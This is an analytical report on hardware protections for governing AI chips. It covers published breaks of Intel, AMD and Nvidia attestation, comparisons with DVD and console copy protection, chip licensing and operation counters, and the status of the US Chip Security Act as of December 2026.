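Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects part of a program from the rest of the computer, in autumn 2015. In August 2018 researchers used software alone to extract the key with which a processor signs its attestation reports. To protect customers' privacy, Intel had designed the reports so that a verifier could tell that a genuine Intel processor had signed them but not which one. This made the flaw especially serious, because one stolen key could be used to sign reports for any number of machines. Intel issued updates and new keys.

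AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), launched in June 2017, protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind cloud companies rent out. In August 2019, researchers showed how to extract the keys behind its attestation. AMD had already fixed the faulty firmware, but its first-generation chips would still load the old version, so a dishonest cloud provider could install that and extract the keys. In March 2021, AMD followed with SEV-SNP, a stronger form of SEV that tied the keys to the firmware version. Five months later, researchers with physical access to the chips extracted keys from SEV-SNP too.

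Intel's counterpart for virtual machines, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), reached the market in January 2023. Nvidia added a protected mode to its data-centre GPUs, with early access in July 2023 and general release in February 2024 (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The mode requires a processor with TDX or SEV, so the GPU's protection is no better than the processor's.

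### Forged reports for under $1,000

At the end of September 2025, The Hacker News reported a physical attack on Intel's and AMD's protections that needed about $50 of equipment. A second attack, on SGX, followed within days and cost under $1,000. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), both worked on Intel servers with an older type of memory. On 28 October, a team led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended the second attack to current servers, again for under $1,000. Intel's notice lists three generations of its server processors as affected, including the newest at the time.

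*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time required at about 15 minutes. The researchers produced a TDX report with meaningless contents that still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek reported that keys obtained this way could also compromise Nvidia's protected mode, and SC Media reported that AI workloads could then run on the compromised system. A verifier could no longer rely on information about the computer around Nvidia's chips, although the chips themselves had not failed.

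Neither processor maker offered a fix. Intel wrote that the result did not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and repeated it for a similar attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. In December 2025, however, AMD patched another flaw that requires physical access, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though it considered the attack outside its threat model. The October flaw is harder to remove because it lies in the circuits that encrypt memory, which no update can replace.

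In Nvidia's paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, including attacks with devices that read data from the computer's memory connections. They exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks. But they rely on the processor maker to protect data in the computer's main memory, and Intel and AMD say they don't defend against attacks with such devices. A customer who read only Nvidia's paper would therefore expect more protection than the complete machine can provide.

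The processor makers' position is reasonable for their usual customers, since a large cloud company would risk its business by sending technicians to tamper with machines. But an operator hiding a training run could tamper with the machines in its own building, using its own staff and taking as much time as it wants.

### More failures in 2026

In April 2026 Tom's Hardware reported a flaw in SEV-SNP that let a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time and required no physical access. AMD had already released updates for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025, according to its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. The updated version number appears in the attestation report, so a verifier can reject machines that have not installed the update.

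Intel has repaired TDX several times. Google and Intel spent five months of 2025 examining two of TDX's newer features, partly with AI tools, and found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*. Intel had fixed all five by February 2026. It published an advisory on TDX flaws it rated high in severity that month and another in August, and issued firmware updates for both.

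The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a physical attack, disclosed on 14 September, that worked even on a fully updated TDX system. Researchers could make a virtual machine under an attacker's control pass as a trusted one. The attack cost under $200 and required control of the server's software and brief access to the machine. Two months later, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported two more flaws in SEV-SNP, one of which also let attackers forge attestation reports. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least four ways to forge attestation reports from current server processors.

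### Eleven protections compared

For the processors, the table gives the time until someone first publicly showed that attestation reports could be forged, because a regulator would rely on those reports. Some processors had other flaws earlier. For example, Intel lists an April 2024 announcement about attacks that also affected TDX. For the Switch, the table uses the date of the first flaw Nintendo couldn't repair.

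| Protection | Release | First public break | Lasted | Who could use the break | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD (CSS) | November 1996 | October 1999 | 2 years 11 months | Anyone, with free software | None |
| HDCP, first version | February 2000 | September 2010 | 10 years 7 months | Anyone able to build or program a suitable device | New version for new devices |
| AACS | March 2006 | December 2006 | 9 months | Anyone with free software and a disc's key | New keys for new discs |
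| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 | 3 years 2 months | Skilled owners at first, almost any owner within a year | Partial |
| Xbox One, original model | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12 years 4 months | Experts, one console at a time | None |
| Intel SGX | Autumn 2015 | August 2018 | Nearly 3 years | Whoever controlled a server's software | Updates and new keys |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 1 year 1 month | Any owner, with a cheap part | New consoles only |
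| AMD SEV | June 2017 | August 2019 | 2 years 2 months | Whoever controlled a server's software | New chips only |
| AMD SEV-SNP | March 2021 | August 2021 | 5 months | Experts with physical access | None by update |
| Intel TDX | January 2023 | October 2025 | 2 years 9 months | Someone with physical access and under $1,000 | None by update |
| Nvidia's protected mode | February 2024 | October 2025 | 1 year 8 months | As for TDX | Depends on Intel and AMD |

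The median protection held for 2 years and 9 months. That is shorter than the working life of most data-centre chips, so a regulator relying on a new protection should expect it to fail publicly while the first chips that have it are still in use.

This small sample is biased because it over-represents famous failures and omits protections that nobody has broken, which have no duration to enter. The Xbox One S, for instance, had been on sale for nine and a half years when its predecessor's protection failed, but it doesn't appear in the table. The typical protection therefore probably lasts longer than the table's median.

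Using the dates of public breaks creates a bias in the opposite direction, because someone may have broken a protection earlier and kept quiet. Even academic researchers usually inform the vendor and wait for a fix before they publish.

A protection can also be broken without many people using the break. Millions of people copied DVDs after 1999, but few will do the delicate electronic work needed to break into a 12-year-old console. The leaked HDCP table seems to have changed little for ordinary viewers, who already had easier ways to get copied films.

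How long a console's copy protection lasts depends as much on people's motives for breaking it as on its engineering. Sony let PlayStation 3 owners install the Linux operating system until September 2009, when it dropped the feature from new consoles. Many skilled hobbyists wanted to run their own software, and the first public break came four months later. Microsoft, by contrast, has let Xbox One owners run their own programs in a developer mode since 2016, and it also sells many of the console's games for ordinary computers. The Xbox One's protection therefore lasted so long partly because people had little interest in breaking it, and a regulator of AI chips could not count on that.

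### What separated short lives from long ones

As AACS showed, key length had little effect on how long a protection held. A secret shared by many devices was a much greater risk. Exposing one table was enough to break the first version of HDCP, and exposing one signing key was enough to break the PlayStation 3's protection. On the Xbox One, an attacker has to repeat the attack on every console.

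AI chips with attestation already have individual keys, but this helps only if the verifier knows which key belongs to which chip. Early SGX reports were anonymous, so a cheating operator could use one stolen key to fake reports from many machines. With a register of keys, a stolen key could impersonate only one machine, and the verifier would detect the forgery if two machines used the same key. All of a vendor's chips would still depend on the vendor's signing key, which a government might steal or order the vendor to misuse.

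Individual keys do not slow down a physical attack by much. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. At 15 minutes per server, one technician could work through them all in about 313 hours, or eight working weeks. Petrie's doubts about physical attacks on this scale no longer hold for the processors in these servers, but they may still hold for the GPUs, whose memory is harder to reach because it sits in the same sealed package as the chip.

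The ability to repair a system after release also made a large difference. CSS had no means of repair, while Intel has a standing procedure. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how the company adds newly signed components to the set that attestation treats as trustworthy, after which all parties have to install them. Chips must also refuse to return to the old version, which AMD's first generation failed to do. Even a perfect repair doesn't undo what happened before it. New AACS keys did not protect discs already sold, and a firmware update won't remove a model that a company trained the month before.

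Online checks gave console owners a reason to accept software updates that repaired the copy protection. Console makers can require the latest software for online play and ban modified machines, so an owner who breaks the protection can lose online play. DVD players never went online, so their owners had no such access to lose.

In most of these cases, attackers had the advantage of physically possessing the device. Buyers could take a disc player or console apart at home, ruin a few and try again for years. The Xbox One is the best evidence that a company can design a device to withstand such owners, but Microsoft had to treat them as the adversary from the start, which Intel and AMD have not done.

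### How inspection would change the odds

The main difference between a data centre under inspection and a living room is physical possession. Inspectors could put seals on the servers and cameras in the halls. Occasional visits without seals would do little to stop an attack that takes 15 minutes. Seals would also create ongoing work for inspectors, because technicians have to open servers to repair them. If one in twenty of the 1,250 servers needed a repair each year, an inspector would have to watch or later check about 63 repairs, more than one a week.

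Inspectors could also help with a weakness in attestation over a network. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a connection meant for a genuine server could end at a compromised one, even when the client had checked a valid report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) explains that the protocol establishes which software is running but not where the server is. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. An inspector in the building could connect directly to a server and compare its key with the register.

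Seals and cameras don't protect against flaws like the one disclosed in April 2026, which anyone in control of the server's software could exploit. Such flaws have to be fixed quickly, which is easier in a data centre than on DVDs already in shops. The verifier could demand a fresh report every day and set a deadline for each update. But a 30-day deadline would leave enough time to cheat, since 5,000 H100s could finish a run at the draft treaty's limit in about six days. The operator might also know of a flaw long before the vendor does. Under a treaty, a state might refuse any updates from a foreign company for fear that they contained hidden functions.

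Chip designers have to build in individual keys and rollback protection, because inspection can't add them to chips that lack them. Ideally, the designers do this after the vendor has accepted that the chip's owner is the adversary.

### When an imperfect lock is enough

A lock doesn't have to be unbreakable if breaking it is risky. Suppose a forbidden training run is worth G to a company, defeating the protection costs C, and the company faces a penalty F with probability p. If it cares only about money, it will cheat when

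G > C + pF

A 20% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable if the company would gain $200 million, spend $1 million and face a $1 billion penalty. If each monthly inspection had an independent 5% chance of finding the tampering, the total chance of detection would pass 20% in the fifth month. The $1 million cost hardly matters. The protection deters cheating mainly by forcing the company to do something that leaves traces and can't later be explained as a mistake.

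DVD encryption offers some support for this argument. In 2008, nine years after DeCSS, the American software company RealNetworks began selling a program that copied DVDs to a computer. The film studios sued, and a US court stopped the sales within days and banned them by injunction in 2009. Determined individuals could already get past the encryption, but the law against circumventing it still stopped a company with assets, staff and a known address. Most AI developers that can afford a large training run are exposed to the law in the same way. A government is not, because its own courts can't fine it and it may value the result of a run more than avoiding any sanction it expects.

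The comparison with DVDs has a weakness. The studios easily found RealNetworks' product because the company advertised it, whereas a forged attestation report looks exactly like a genuine one. Penalties can deter forgery only if the verifier has some other source of evidence, such as a broken seal, an employee willing to talk or a power meter outside the operator's control. For example, if an operator made a thousand busy servers report that they were idle, the meter would still show them drawing several megawatts.

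## Chip licences, operation counters and the Chip Security Act

Recognising a workload depends on readings that the operator can't forge, but researchers have repeatedly shown how to forge the reports meant to guarantee those readings. Some proposals therefore require the chip only to count its operations and stop when an allowance runs out, or to help prove which country it is in. Disguising training as inference wouldn't defeat either measure, because neither depends on what the chip is computing.

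### A chip that spends an allowance

O'Gara and colleagues use the term "offline licensing" for chips that work only while they hold a valid licence. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which the licence is an allowance of computing. A renewal would go roughly like this:

1. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the licensing body.
2. If the licensing body agrees to renew, it uses its private key to sign a licence containing that number.
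3. The chip checks the signature with a public key in its permanent memory and tops up the allowance. The random number stops the owner from loading the same licence twice.
4. Each computation uses up some of the allowance. When nothing is left, the chip stops until the next licence arrives.

The chip needs no internet connection, because someone could deliver the licence on a memory stick. It doesn't need a clock either, unlike a chip that has to enforce an expiry date.

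Petrie would put this circuitry in thousands of small blocks spread over the chip, each able to shut off essential logic. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. This is consistent with Ansari's figure of less than 1% of the chip's area. An attacker who disabled one block would still face the other 9,999. But Ansari points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

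The blocks also depend on the licensing body keeping its private key secret, because anyone who stole it could license every chip. Storing the public key in permanent memory stops an owner from substituting another one, but it also stops the licensing body from replacing it if the private key leaks. Sony, by contrast, could send PlayStation 3 owners new keys in an update.

The size of the allowance determines how quickly a refusal takes effect. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed does about 10²¹ operations a month. If 5,000 of them had just received a month's allowance, they could do 5 × 10²⁴ operations after the licensing body cut them off, five times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. With a day's allowance, they could do only about a sixth of the limit. But the licensing body would have to issue 150,000 licences a month for this one cluster, and if the licensing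 body's computers failed for two days, every service running on the chips would stop.

### What a count can rule out

A hundred H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁴ operations. If their counters show a lower total, the operator can't have completed a banned run on those chips alone, however it disguised the work. The verifier can establish this without a classifier or false alarms, but it needs accurate counters and a complete list of the operator's chips. It also has to consider whether several operators, each below the limit, have trained one model together.

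An operation count above the limit reveals very little about the type of workload. In about six days, 5,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations whether they were training a model or answering customers' questions, so a regulator who relied on counts alone would have to interrupt both.

| Question | What a count shows | What the verifier still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Could these chips have completed a banned run? | They could not, if the total is below the limit | A full list of chips |
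| Did they work on one large job or many small ones? | Nothing | Records of traffic between chips |
| Did they train a model or run one? | Nothing | Classification |
| Did they run an approved model? | Nothing | A check of the weights |
| Are they in a permitted country? | Nothing | A location check or an inspection |

Counting is therefore most useful for deciding whom to examine. Universities and small companies would mostly stay below the limit, so the verifier could use classifiers and inspectors only for the few operators above it.

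### A second processor that watches the first

A more ambitious design would put a separate processor beside the AI chip to check what the chip does. Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. According to Ansari, a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure would monitor all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip.

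This would let it keep a running total for a model instead of a chip, but chips that exchange results could count the same operations twice. Suppose two chips have each done 100 operations on the same model. After they exchange results, each holds a model that took 200 operations. If they exchange results again and add their totals, they get 400, although neither has done any more work. Ansari says the guarantee processor could prevent this double-counting.

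The design's rules would be software, so the parties could update them after the chips were in use. Its designers suggest using it to control where a model runs and to let outsiders evaluate a model without seeing its weights, as well as to limit the computing that goes into a model. A guarantee processor could also enforce a list of approved models by checking a model's hash before passing the weights to the chip.

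A chip with software to enforce a rule on training would have much better evidence for classifying workloads than a power meter, since it could read the program's instructions. But the operator could still write an unfamiliar program, which the software would have to classify as training or not. The chip could refuse all unfamiliar programs, but researchers who write new ones every day would find it hard to use.

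Ansari considers one enclosure easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who got through the enclosure would defeat all the checks at once. Nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through the guarantee processor. The slowdown could be considerable, because an H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs.

A cheaper option is to adapt the performance counters that chips already have. A vendor could add a maximum count, set by a licence. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a dishonest operator, because engineers designed the counters to find faults and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. Ansari suggests using them for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate, and keeping the enclosed processor for cases that need more assurance.

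The components of a FlexHEG exist separately. Petrie and colleagues recommend basing the guarantee processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two security circuit designs that anyone can inspect. But in an April 2026 review, Ansari found no working prototype of a chip that meters its own computing securely enough for governance.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rated the maturity of 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale adapted from technology readiness levels. Workload recognition scored well above operation counting, although counting is the simpler task.

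| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Meaning of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Workload classification where operators cooperate | Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist |
| Workload classification that withstands evasion | Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| On-chip metering of operations | Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype |

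The order makes sense because classifiers can use sensors that chips already have, while a trustworthy meter needs new circuits. Ansari alone assigned the ratings, based on other people's results published from 2022 to 2026, and did not test any hardware. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

The first rating is based largely on the 95% accuracy that researchers achieved on recordings from MIT's supercomputer. Ansari describes this as accuracy in identifying AI training, although every labelled job in those recordings was training. Rahman and Tajdari's results are now better evidence for the rating.

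Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test two months later. Their results make the "near-term" rating plausible for a cloud provider, but it looks optimistic for an operator that owns its chips as long as GPUs can't sign their sensor readings.

Aarne and colleagues estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy. A programme that started in December 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari reports that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continued, training runs would be about 2,000 times larger by mid-2032 than in December 2026, and any limit fixed in the circuits would be far out of date.

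The delay also creates a political problem. A government can impose new circuits fairly easily while a few companies in allied countries design and make nearly all advanced chips, but Ansari expects this concentration to decline over roughly the time that metering needs.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been considering a much narrower requirement in the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling American AI chips to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" for checking whether someone has illegally diverted them to a "destination of concern", which doesn't depend on what the chips compute.

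Under the bill, a mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and regular audits at the buyer's site would count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements from the companies that hold the chips, and location signals from the chips as options. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the bill could take effect without any change to a chip.

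Location signals are the most technical option. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. If the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

d = vt / 2

where v is the speed of light in a cable, about 200,000 kilometres a second. A reply after five milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres. An operator can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, provided that nobody has stolen the chip's key and answered in its place.

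Under the March text, the basic requirement would apply within one year of enactment. Companies would also have to report any sign of tampering and any chips whose location they could not confirm. The Commerce Department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. If the law were enacted in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might therefore not be required until the end of 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects to these deadlines and to merely "periodic" inspections, because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

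The bill would also let the department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory because a later treaty could use it. Operation counters and attestation both need such a record, but this one would omit chips that American companies use in the United States, because the bill covers only exports.

### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

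The Chip Security Act was not yet law. Its supporters were trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House and Senate then had to agree on a common text.

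Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott had been the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills. Congress had not released the final text, which might differ from the March version. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president to sign it.

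One of the two companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips in foreign data centres over the internet. Location checks would not reveal this use, because the chips stay where they are allowed to be. The other companion bill, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking machines.

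### What industry and China object to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment.

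Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to monitor the performance of their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool against smuggling (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News put the tool's coverage at 100,000 GPUs and noted that Nvidia had given no start date for the requirement.

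Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took no position on the Chip Security Act in his written testimony to Scott's committee on 3 December. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he promised to share information with the government and wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he acknowledged smuggling of computers containing Nvidia chips and said that some customers and countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence. He also said it is hard to know who uses a chip after intermediaries resell it or rent it out.

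Nvidia has objected much more strongly to controls built into the hardware. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post against "kill switches" and "backdoors" in chips because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. He distinguished them from optional software that the user controls. The objection has some force against licensing, because someone who stole the licensing key could approve forbidden work, and an attacker who blocked renewals could shut down data centres. It is weaker against a counter that only reports a total, since nobody could use the counter to stop a chip.

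Supporters of the bill think tracking is a modest demand. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants each exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Scott argued similarly at the hearing that national security must come before profit.

The Chinese government opposes the export measures as a whole. In July 2026, after the move to add the three bills to the defence package, Beijing denounced the US restrictions as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A year earlier, on 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

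That dispute matters for treaty proposals, because a government that suspects an American export chip of containing a tracker would be very unlikely to accept a guarantee processor that an American company had designed and could update. Open designs such as OpenTitan partly address the objection, because Chinese engineers could inspect every circuit in the plans. They would still have to confirm that the factory had followed those plans, and both governments would have to agree on who could sign new rules.

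### From tracking chips to licensing them

No law in force appears to require a chip to classify its workloads. The EU relies on developers' own figures, and US export licences depend on the chip, its buyer and its destination. The Commerce Department has also issued new rules on remote access to GPU servers. These rules particularly affect Malaysia and Singapore, and Nvidia says it will apply them worldwide.

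Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. The licensing system would not necessarily include an operation counter. The licensing body could refuse an operator it suspected of forbidden training, but it would need evidence from somewhere other than the licence.
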